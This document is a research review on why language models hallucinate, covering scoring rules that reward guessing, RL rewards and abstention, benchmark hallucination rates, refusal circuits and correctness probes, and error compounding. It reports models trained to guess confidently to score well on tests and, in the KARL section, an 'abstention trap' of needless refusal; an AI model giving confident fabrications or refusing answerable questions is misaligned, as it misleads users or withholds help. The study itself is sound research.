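On the questions as written, o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but made more than three times as many errors. Subtracting more than about 0.08 of a point per error would put GPT-5-mini ahead. When told to guess, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining, and its accuracy rose above o4-mini's.

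The table also indicates that GPT-5-mini mostly abstained on questions it would have answered wrongly. The instruction led it to attempt another 61.7% of the questions, but its accuracy rose by only 5.8 points. If its other answers stayed much the same, about 9% of the extra guesses were right, compared with 43% of the answers it gave without the instruction.

These figures vary somewhat between runs. A table that Kalai and colleagues took from OpenAI's documentation lists GPT-5-mini at 22% correct and 26% wrong, and o4-mini at 24% correct and 75% wrong. The ranking by accuracy is the same.

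### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how a test will be scored, which they call an open rubric. To see whether this would change which techniques look worth adopting, they scored a simple method for reducing hallucination with and without an open rubric. In this method, the model answers a question twice, independently, then receives both answers and judges whether they agree. If they do, it gives the first answer. Otherwise, it abstains.

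They ran this check on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with four leading models of the time. Each cell below shows the model's average score without the check, then with it.

| Model | No rule stated, $L=0$ | No rule stated, $L=1$ | Rule stated, $L=0$ | Rule stated, $L=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
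| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

With $L=0$ the score is plain accuracy, and subtracting the $L=1$ score from it gives the share of wrong answers. When the questions stated no rule, the check cut GPT-5's errors from 44% to 14% of questions but also lowered its accuracy by 7 points. Errors also fell by about two thirds for Gemini and Grok, and by a third for Claude. A developer who compared models by accuracy would still have rejected the check for all four models. When the questions stated the rule, the check improved every score.

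The gains in the $L=0$ column come from a different procedure. Under that stated rule, the model is told to guess every time, so a check that ends in abstention would not help. The experimenters instead had the model choose the better of its two answers.

Stating a one-point penalty also helped without any check, raising Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22. The models abstained more as the stated penalty grew, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, which is worse than a program that refused every question and scored zero. The threshold $t$ helps only if a model estimates $p$ reasonably well, and these models overestimated it.

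Kalai and colleagues call the experiment stylized. They used default settings and did not equalize costs, so the results do not rank the four models. They also concede that people rarely state a penalty for wrong answers when they ask a question, so tests without a rubric are closer to ordinary use. They acknowledge too that sorting replies into right, wrong and abstaining leaves no category for "I would guess...". A larger limitation is that they did not train a model. The experiment shows that scoring can decide whether a technique looks like an improvement, but not how much past leaderboards contributed to guessing in today's models. Measuring that requires changing what a model is rewarded for and observing what it does.

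### Learning to answer from unfamiliar examples

Another explanation is that fine-tuning, in which developers train a pretrained model on example questions and good answers, can teach a model to fabricate even when the example answers are accurate. Suppose an example asks for an obscure person's birthday and gives the correct date. If the model did not learn that date in pretraining, it cannot lower its loss by recalling it. It can memorize the date, but it can also learn to answer questions of this form with a specific date, and this habit carries over to other people whose birthdays it does not know.

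In 2024, Zorik Gekhman and colleagues sorted questions by whether a model could already answer them, then fine-tuned the model on mixtures containing different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts more slowly than the known ones. As it learned them, it made more errors on questions it could answer before, roughly in proportion to the number of unknown facts it had learned. Stopping the training early prevented much of this increase in errors.

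Katie Kang and colleagues instead varied the answers attached to the unfamiliar examples. Their models tended to answer unfamiliar test questions the way those examples had taught, so models trained on examples labelled "I don't know" said "I don't know". This is more direct evidence for a learned habit of answering than the errors Gekhman and colleagues measured, which might partly reflect forgetting.

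*TIAR* (2026), a paper on teaching models to abstain, describes two methods, R-tuning and Alignment for Honesty, that fine-tune a model on data where the answer to some questions is "I don't know". A later test, *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), put supervised training in abstention before reinforcement learning. This could improve abstention recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstains, but only when used carefully. A likely difficulty is that the labels have to match what each model knows. If a question is labeled "I don't know" because one model cannot answer it, another model that can would learn to withhold its answer.

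### Why findings on reinforcement learning conflict

Kalai and colleagues list reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's preferences between its answers, as an effective remedy for hallucination. Yet OpenAI's plots show that GPT-4 was less well calibrated after reinforcement learning. Both findings can be true because a model can lose calibration either by abstaining more or by becoming overconfident.

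The effect also depends on whether the people comparing answers can check them. Someone who looks up a birthday will mark down an invented one, but someone who can't check it can judge the answer only by its tone and detail. Developers can also include abstentions in the comparisons. *TIAR* describes 2024 work by Cheng and colleagues, who collected several answers to each question and used preference learning to teach models to choose "I don't know".

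The evidence that reinforcement learning encourages guessing is stronger when a program checks the final answer and gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including an abstention. Developers widely use such rewards for mathematics and code. These rewards apply the benchmarks' scoring rule during training, and *TIAR* argues that they teach the model to do well on tests by guessing when it should abstain. In *TruthRL* (2025), abstention quickly fell to nearly zero under this reward.

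The arithmetic of a common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), helps explain the fall. The model writes several answers to the same question, and each receives a reward. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

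*TruthRL* gives the example of a group containing one abstention and one hallucination. If both earn a reward of 0, neither has an advantage, and the model learns nothing from the pair. If the group also contains a correct answer, both fall below the average reward. A right-or-wrong reward can therefore discourage abstention or have no effect on it, but never encourage it. If a wrong answer instead earns −1 and an abstention still earns 0, the abstention in the original pair has an advantage of 1 and the hallucination has an advantage of −1.

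### Paying models to abstain

The threshold derived for tests reappears in this kind of training. Take a group with $c$ correct answers, $w$ wrong ones and some abstentions, and let the rewards be 1, $-L$ and 0. An abstention has a positive advantage when the group's average reward is negative, which means

$$c < Lw, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad \frac{c}{c+w} < \frac{L}{1+L}$$

Training thus encourages abstention when the model's attempts at a question succeed less often than the threshold requires.

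With a penalty of 1, the models in *TruthRL* kept abstaining at a meaningful rate. During training, they abstained more often on questions where none of their attempts was correct, and less often where at least one was. This suggests that they were learning which questions to decline, rather than just becoming more reluctant in general. The result is also a fairly direct test of the incentive account, because changing how training scored an abstention relative to an error changed whether the models kept abstaining.

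*KARL* (2026) reports a worse outcome with the same three rewards. Early in training, the models learned about abstaining mostly from groups that contained only wrong answers and abstentions. They refused needlessly, which kept accuracy from improving and sometimes lowered it. The paper calls this an "abstention trap", and the models did not recover from it.

A smaller penalty would not help in groups with no correct answer. Suppose six of eight answers are wrong and two are abstentions. With a penalty of 1, each abstention has an advantage of about 1.7. With a penalty of 0.1, the advantage is the same, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the change. These groups are common when a model knows little about the training questions. If each attempt has a 5% chance of being right, about 66% of groups of eight contain no correct answer, compared with about 6% if the chance is 30%.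 If a model abstains in all eight, every reward is equal, so every advantage is zero and the rewards no longer train it to attempt an answer. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) is about this kind of collapse under error penalties. *KARL* replaces the fixed rewards with a scheme that accounts for what the model knows.

This may be why model size matters. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models*, moderate rewards for abstaining substantially reduced wrong answers across several models and datasets. The loss in overall performance was not severe, particularly in larger models. A larger model usually knows more of the answers, so fewer of its groups would consist entirely of errors and abstentions.

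*TIAR* also describes a 2026 method by Wu and colleagues that applies an open rubric during training and lets the user set the threshold for abstaining. The user states a risk score $t$ between 0 and 1, and the model receives a reward of $2t - 1$ for abstaining. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, an answer with probability $p$ of being correct has an expected reward of $2p - 1$, so abstaining has the higher expected reward whenever $p$ is below $t$.

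### Hallucination rates in late 2026

The most current comparison of commercial models comes from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests them independently. Its benchmark asks factual questions and accepts abstentions. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced it with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The current version has 3,000. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

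$$\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers} + \text{partial answers} + \text{questions not attempted}}$$

The rate excludes correct answers, so it measures how often a model gave a wrong answer when it did not give a right one. The October figures below come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and the November ones from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Google's models ran at high reasoning effort and the others at maximum.

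| Model | Date | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October 2026 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October 2026 | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | October 2026 | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November 2026 | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 59% |

A model with a high rate can still get most questions right. Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly and has a net score (percentage correct minus percentage wrong) of 67, so it answers about 12% incorrectly. These wrong answers make up more than half of the 21% of questions it does not get right. Gemini 4 Argon answers only 48% correctly and about 2% incorrectly.

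Whether a model should guess or say it does not know depends on how harmful an error is. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that, on an earlier version of the test, Argon had 50% accuracy and a 15% hallucination rate, while GPT-6 Astra had 63% and 51%. Their net scores, which in effect subtract one point for each wrong answer, were almost equal at 42 and 43. With no penalty, GPT-6 Astra leads by 13 points, but with a penalty of three points, Argon would lead by about 28 to 6. When Artificial Analysis revised the question set in October, Argon's hallucination rate fell from 15% to 4% while GPT-6 Astra's barely changed, so rates from different versions are not comparable.

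Models have improved a great deal by this measure. When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that even the best models gave only slightly more right answers than wrong ones. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's hallucination rate had fallen from 92% to 51% with the release of GPT-6 Astra.

Artificial Analysis also rewards abstaining in its headline ranking, much as Kalai and colleagues recommend. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* bases 10% of the overall index on accuracy on this test and another 5% on avoiding hallucination. With these weights, a model with Gemini 4 Carbon's results would raise its score by making an extra guess only if the guess had a better than 58% chance of being right. But 5% is a small share, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points higher on the index than GPT-6 Astra despite a hallucination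 rate nine points higher.

The companies do not disclose enough about their models' architectures, data and training to show whether the spread from 4% to 59% reflects differences in how they reward guessing. Settings at the time of use also affect the rate, which for Gemini 4 Carbon is 4% at medium reasoning effort and 11% at high. A model does not have to be powerful to have a low rate. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the benchmark's page, at 8%. Kalai and colleagues suggest why this can happen, using questions in Māori as an example. A model that has learned no Māori can decline them all, while one that has learned some must determine each time whether it has learned enough to answer.

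## Can a model tell what it does not know?

Suppose a model names the wrong band when asked who played their first gig at the Boardwalk club (it was Oasis). The fact may be missing from its parameters, or it may be stored but not retrieved by the question. It is also possible that the model's internal activations indicate that the answer is doubtful, but the model gives it anyway. The user sees the same confident wrong answer in all three cases.

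The explanations lead to different predictions. If the model lacks the fact, rewording the question or adding reasoning should produce it no more often than guessing would. If the fact is stored but not retrieved, the model should produce it when given a better cue. If the model represents uncertainty internally but does not express it, its internal activity should differ between right and wrong answers, and altering that activity should change whether it answers. The explanations can overlap, because a model can lack a fact and also represent that lack internally.

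### Missing facts and unretrieved facts

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage, cut off just before the answer, and had it either complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. They counted the fact as stored if most of the gradable answers to either task were correct. They counted it as known only if the model also passed four questions without the passage (for example, two that gave the venue and asked for the band, and two that did the reverse).

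GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26–34% of them without a chain of thought and 11–12% with one. Part of the gap between storage and recall comes from the definitions, since a fact counts as stored after one success but as known only after four. Comparing popular and obscure facts avoids this problem because the same definitions apply to both. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of facts from the most visited pages and 94.5% from the least visited. It directly recalled 84.6% of the stored popular facts but only 63.3% of the stored obscure ones.

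Models cite famous papers more accurately than obscure ones. This may be partly because they have stored some rare facts but fail to retrieve them. Model size seems to affect storage more than retrieval. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model had not stored fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion.

Chains of thought also helped in the way the retrieval explanation predicts. In models trained to reason, they recovered 40–65% of the facts that were stored but not directly recalled, compared with 5–20% of the facts that were not stored. However, Wikipedia facts are fairly prominent, and a birthday that appears once in a corpus, or never, may still not be stored.

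### Testing reasoning against priors

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, looked for errors that models make despite having the relevant facts. They wrote 2,925 descriptions that each fitted two similar scientists, then added to each description one fact that ruled out one of the scientists. They asked the model to choose between the two names, giving it only the names and the description in one condition and adding both scientists' profiles in the other. Separate questions tested whether the model knew the decisive fact about each candidate.

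| Model and setting | Errors, names only | Errors, profiles supplied | Share of names-only errors where the model knew both facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 23.9% | 0.2% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high thinking | 6.2% | 0% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, chat | 37.2% | 3.4% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.6% | 0% | 45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low thinking | 2.5% | 0% | 78% |
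| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high thinking | 3.2% | 0% | 80% |
| GPT-5.2, low thinking | 11.8% | 0% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2, high thinking | 10.3% | 0% | 53% |

Gemini's low error rates cannot be fairly compared with the others' because Gemini helped write the questions. In every family, many errors occurred on questions where the model could state both facts when asked directly. Models lacked both facts in at most 5.5% of errors. Supplying the profiles removed nearly all the errors, so the models could compare two scientists when given the facts. This supports a version of the retrieval explanation in which the model can retrieve each fact alone but fails to use it when choosing.

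Hu and colleagues propose that common associations in the training text override the decisive fact. In their example, a description says that a physicist did not formulate special relativity, and a model choosing between Fermi and Einstein picks Einstein because the theory and the name so often occur together. They derive approximately

$$\frac{P(\text{wrong}\mid z)}{P(\text{right}\mid z)} \gtrsim \frac{\pi_s}{\pi_*}\cdot\frac{P(\text{wrong}\mid z, s)}{P(\text{right}\mid z, *)}$$

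where $z$ is the prompt, $s$ is the misleading association, $*$ is the one the question calls for, and $\pi$ is how common each is in pretraining. If the misleading association is common enough, the wrong answer becomes the more probable one. But the derivation assumes that, once the two candidates are given, the rest of the prompt does not change the relative odds of the two associations. That is close to assuming that the model ignores the decisive fact, which is what the theory was meant to explain.

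The data also count against the simplest version of the explanation from priors, that models prefer famous names. With low thinking, Claude erred on 17.4% of questions when the wrong scientist was more famous than the right one, and on 34.2% when the wrong scientist was not. The difference went the same way in all eight settings. Hu and colleagues infer that the misleading association must be more specific, such as one between a person and an award, but they had no access to the training data and so could not measure how common any association was. Their evidence that models fail to use facts they have is therefore much stronger than their evidence that priors are the reason.

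They also wrote 500 everyday questions in which the prompt states everything the model needs. Asked a similar question, whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, many models recommend walking, which leaves the car at home. On the 500 questions, error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek's chat model. The three explanations don't cover these errors, because no fact is missing from the prompt.

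### How a familiar name switches off a refusal

Evidence about what a model registers has to come from inside the network. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. They built an approximate copy of it out of "features", which are patterns of activity that tend to respond to one recognizable concept. They traced how the features influence each other, then tested their hypotheses by strengthening or suppressing features in the original model.

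The model completed the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball". When a user asked the chat assistant which sport Batkin plays, it apologized and replied that it had no definite record of him. Lindsey and colleagues traced the apology to a group of "can't answer" features. The chat format itself activates these features, so the assistant declines by default, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen this default. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppress both groups, and the model answers "Basketball".

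Strengthening the known-answer features in the Batkin question made the model name a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. Suppressing them in the Jordan question sometimes made it produce words such as "Underspecified". But strengthening the unfamiliar-name features alone did not make the model decline to answer about Jordan, and the interventions that worked were large compared with the features' normal activity. The circuit is probably only part of the mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those successes.

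The same circuit can produce a false answer when a name is familiar but the answer is not available. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Some of the known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they suppressed the refusal. When the experimenters suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. For Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it declined without any intervention.

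In the Karpathy case, the signal that should have indicated ignorance was wrong because it responded to the name and not to the particular fact, so the model seems to have answered without registering that it did not know. It is unclear whether the model had stored the title of a real Karpathy paper, since no one tried to elicit one with a better cue.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar features in Google's Gemma 2 models and in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then looked for features that were active for only one of these groups across all four types of entity. One feature responded to the film "12 Angry Men", and another to the invented "20 Angry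 Men" and the misspelled "Michael Joordan".

To test whether these features affected the model's behavior, the experimenters replaced the internal state $x$ with $x + \alpha d$, where $d$ is a feature's direction and $\alpha$ sets how strongly it is added. On 100 questions about unknown entities, strengthening the unknown-entity feature in Gemma 2 2B raised refusals to almost 100%. Removing that feature's direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly, though it made the model invent details about a made-up player. The effects were weaker in the larger models. The added vector was also about twice the size of the state it modified, so the features' normal activity may have much smaller effects.

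The features also influenced retrieval, so recognition affects both whether the model answers and how well it can look up the answer. Certain attention components copy an entity's attributes to the place where the model writes its answer, and they attended less to the entity's name when the unknown-entity feature was stronger.

### Reading correctness from internal activity

Recognizing a name differs from detecting whether an answer is right. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues had models propose an answer and then estimate the probability that it was true. They also trained models to predict, before proposing an answer, whether they would know it. Both methods worked fairly well, but the second was poorly calibrated on new kinds of tasks.

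Later researchers mostly trained probes, which are small classifiers that predict correctness from a model's internal activity. The usual score is AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Ferrando and colleagues got 0.73 from a single feature, measured before the model began its answer, on questions it did not refuse. The feature also responds to ordinary text about undisclosed information, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. This is one of the more direct signs of doubt that is present in a model's internal activity but not expressed in its answers.

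Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, improved error detection by reading the tokens that contain the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about Connecticut's capital. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, their probe scored 0.85 for Mistral-7B-Instruct, compared with 0.75 for the best method based on output probabilities. When the probe chose among 30 sampled answers to each question, accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points in some groups of questions where the model showed no preference for the correct answer. Gekhman and colleagues report a similar gap in *Inside-Out* (2025). Their probe ranked answers better than any score based on the model's outputs in all 12 combinations of model and question type, by an average of 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

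These results seem to show that models have knowledge they do not express, but a probe can succeed for other reasons. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a 0.6-billion-parameter model whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time. A probe scored 0.96, but the difference between the model's own scores for "yes" and "no" already gave 0.89. These differences ranked the conclusions well but were all on the "yes" side of the threshold, and shifting the threshold raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Much of the information about whether a conclusion followed was therefore already in the output scores, and was lost only when the model turned them into a word.

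That experiment concerns logic, and its explanation may not apply to questions about birthdays. But Villuri and colleagues also found that, when models write free answers, ten features of the visible text predicted correctness at least as well as probes did. A probe may therefore detect the style of a wrong answer rather than an internal record that the answer is wrong.

Question difficulty is another confounder. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that internal activity predicted correctness at most about three percentage points better than features of the prompt did, a difference within the noise. The paper suggests this is to be expected, because a network has to represent its decision to refuse in order to produce the refusal, but need not represent whether its answer is correct, which depends on the world. *Operational Proto-Introspection in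 Looped Language Models* (2026) found that early in a model's reasoning, internal activity added little once difficulty was taken into account, but still helped distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question.

### Do the readings carry over to new subjects?

If a model had a general internal signal for being wrong, a probe trained to detect it on one subject should work on others. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the others. The probes rarely did better than output probabilities, except between tasks that needed similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) offer a geometric explanation in *Correctness Is a Direction*. In two of the three models they compared, the directions that separated right from wrong answers on science questions, school biology and common misconceptions were nearly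 perpendicular.

Other work from 2026 mostly agrees. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) trained detectors on each of six subjects in five models and found that different subjects involved different neurons. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) reports that its probes do not transfer robustly between substantially different datasets.

The most encouraging result comes from *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* by Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), who added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained a probe to detect whether that word was accurate. Right and wrong answers appeared equally often with each word, so the probe could not predict the label from the answer's style or the added word alone. Probes trained only on TriviaQA then scored 0.68–0.74 on one new set of factual questions and 0.57–0.68 on another, and beat conventional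 probes in five of six comparisons. Some of the signal therefore carries over to new datasets, at least in the three small models tested, but 0.57 is barely better than guessing, and all three datasets consist of factual questions.

Errors may be especially hard to detect when a model has the relevant facts but misuses them. On the scientist questions, Hu and colleagues' probes of Llama 3.1 8B scored only 0.57–0.66. The best probe reached only 0.73 even on the questions where the model had both facts.

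### Why training built the circuit

The interventions are good evidence that recognition signals help determine whether a model answers, but they do not show why training produced signals that respond to names more than to facts. One clue is that Ferrando and colleagues found their features in the base version of Gemma 2, before chat training, and that the same features controlled refusals in the chat version. Recognizing a name is useful for predicting text because it indicates whether there are attributes to look up. Fine-tuning then seems to have connected this existing signal to refusal. This fits Lindsey and colleagues' account, in which the base model guesses a sport and the assistant is trained to decline.

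Several causes could still explain why the connection fails for someone like Karpathy. The refusal examples in fine-tuning may have involved mostly obscure names, so the model never learned to decline questions about familiar ones. Rewards for guessing could have allowed even weak familiarity with a name to suppress a refusal. Or the network may have no reliable signal for individual facts that fine-tuning could use. Each cause would leave much the same circuit in the finished model, so telling them apart would require training copies of one base model with different refusal examples and rewards, then comparing how strongly a familiar name suppresses refusal in each.

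## Does one early error cause the next?

When a model answers a question it should have declined, its wrong answer becomes part of the text it continues from. Discussions of what happens next often mix the claim that a long answer will almost certainly contain an error with the claim that one error makes further errors more likely. These claims rest on different evidence, and the second can weaken the first.

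### LeCun's formula

Yann LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, pictured all possible token sequences as a tree, with the correct answers as a smaller tree inside it. If each token has a probability $e$ of taking the text outside the smaller tree, an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

With $e = 0.001$, a 1,000-token answer has about a 37% chance of being correct, and a 5,000-token answer has less than a 1% chance. LeCun concluded that autoregressive models are "doomed" and that only a major redesign could fix the problem. He was still making the argument in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

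*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same algebra. If each step succeeds with probability $p$, a model has an even chance of completing $\ln(0.5)/\ln(p)$ steps without error. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%, so a small gain in accuracy per step makes much longer tasks possible.

Critics usually attack the assumption that errors are independent. LeCun himself called it a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) notes in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* But the argument can do without it. Let $e_t$ be the chance that token $t$ leaves the tree of correct answers, given that no earlier token has. Then, however the errors depend on each other,

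$$P(\text{correct}) = \prod_{t=1}^{n}(1-e_t)$$

This product falls towards zero if $e_t$ stays above some fixed positive level, but it can level off if $e_t$ shrinks quickly enough as the text grows. It doesn't depend on what happens after the first error. Suppose one token in 1,000 is wrong on average, but errors come in bursts of ten. A burst then starts about once in 10,000 tokens, and about 90% of 1,000-token answers contain no errors, compared with 37% if errors are independent. So if errors cause further errors while the average error rate stays the same, more answers are error-free, but the rest contain more errors each.

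### Errors at a few decisive tokens

The formula also gives every token the same risk. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, propose separate error rates for $k$ key tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives, and for the rest:

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

Arbuzov and colleagues cite a measurement in which about 9% of tokens in natural text depended on distant context. Concentrating errors in these key tokens is not enough to keep long answers accurate. If 9% of tokens are key, each with a 1% error rate, and the others are always right, a 1,000-token answer is entirely correct about 40% of the time and a 10,000-token answer almost never. The decay slows only if the number of key tokens, $k$, grows more slowly than the text. They expect this because even a book depends on a limited number of critical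 decisions, but they acknowledge that nobody has measured all three quantities together on one benchmark.

There is better evidence that some tokens matter much more than others. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) found that models generate only a minority of the tokens in a chain of thought with high uncertainty, and that these tokens often determine which line of reasoning follows. In arithmetic experiments in *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025), a mistake on one of a few "critical tokens" always led to a wrong final answer.

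In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) examined the step where a model begins its answer to a factual question. In nine instruction-tuned models, 16–47% of wrong answers came after the model had given at least 20% probability to the opening tokens of the correct answer. In about four fifths of these cases, the model wrote a correct opening token but continued with the wrong answer, such as "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". A high probability for "Adam" is therefore weak evidence that the model was about to name Smith. In the remaining cases, which made up only 3–10% of all wrong answers, the model chose a different opening token and may have lost the correct answer at that step.

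### Can a model repair its own error?

An early reply to LeCun, in the online discussion *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, was that a model can write a wrong answer and then revise it, so the probability of error can fall as well as rise. Whether this refutes the formula depends on what counts as correct. If a solution that contains an error and its correction counts as correct, the output never left LeCun's tree of correct answers, and $e$ should count only the errors the model fails to repair. Some theorists still assume that repair never happens. For example, *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) measures an output's distance from a reference text in a way that later tokens can never reduce.

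In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether models repair errors in the text they are continuing. Each model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution to a school mathematics problem. Another model then inserted an error, for instance by changing an overtime rate from 1.2 to 1.5 times normal pay, and the original model continued as if it had written all of the text itself.

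| Model | Correct without an inserted error | Correct with one |
|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8% | 12.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% |
| QwQ 32B Preview (reasoning) | 95.2% | 66.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 96.4% | 89.3% |

For the small models, one early error nearly always ruined the answer, much as LeCun's argument implies. R1 recovered from most such errors. As Silver and colleagues point out, the inserted errors may have been easier to notice than a model's own, because another model wrote them and they often contradicted the question.

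Later work suggests that models find it harder to notice an error than to correct it. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) studied four open models that were not trained as reasoning models, and attributes their failures of self-correction mainly to not detecting errors as they write. Even when told where the error was, the models reached a correct solution less than 40% of the time. Self-correction is also hard to teach from examples. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) trained models on solutions with artificial errors and corrections, but they did not learn to correct their own mistakes, even when the artificial errors covered the plausible mistakes. The main method for teaching self-correction is now reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on its own attempts. The habit of rechecking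 also carries a risk, since reasoning models can get stuck in loops.

### Exposure bias

Exposure bias is a long-standing explanation for the second claim, that one error makes another more likely. A model trained by teacher forcing is not trained to continue from its own mistakes, so its first error leaves it with a context unlike those in training, where it is more likely to err again.

In the worst case, a model gets every step wrong after its first mistake. If its chance of error is 0.1% at each step before then, it makes about five errors on average over 100 steps, compared with 0.1 if errors were independent. The chance of a text with no errors is about 90% in both cases. For short texts, the expected number of errors in the worst case grows roughly with the square of the length.

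Two papers from before ChatGPT disagree about how much errors accumulate in practice. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) found that the mismatch between training and generation reduced quality somewhat, but that the loss was limited and did not grow with the length of the preceding text, and that models tend to recover from distorted text. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) found that errors do accumulate and make the generated text worse. It adds that perplexity, the standard measure of next-token prediction, misses this accumulation, which is expected because perplexity is normally computed with correct preceding text. Some of the disagreement may come from what counts as recovery, since a model can return to fluent, consistent prose without withdrawing a false statement.

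Multiplication provides a cleaner example. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the numbers multiplied, so the answer's other digits should not affect how well a model predicts it. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) reports that models predicted the last digit more accurately and more confidently when the earlier digits were correct than when they were wrong.

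Sinha and colleagues found the same dependence over longer tasks. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. To separate the effect of errors from that of length, the researchers rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier totals was wrong. They counted a new total as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that previous total was wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of wrong totals rose. Very large models remained accurate in long conversations without errors, but earlier errors still reduced their accuracy.

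Exposure bias is only one possible reason that errors follow errors. People who make several mistakes in a document tend to make more, so a good predictor of text should assign a higher probability to further errors after a run of them. Sinha and colleagues offer a similar explanation, which fits the finding that larger models are also affected. On this view, the model makes further errors because its training objective rewards predicting them, not because the text is unfamiliar.

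Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were unaffected, even when every earlier total was wrong. This could be because reinforcement learning had trained them to get the right result instead of continuing the pattern. But the setup also removed their reasoning from earlier turns, and they did not look back at their old answers. Removing the history from ordinary models also helped, so the result does not show that the training was responsible.

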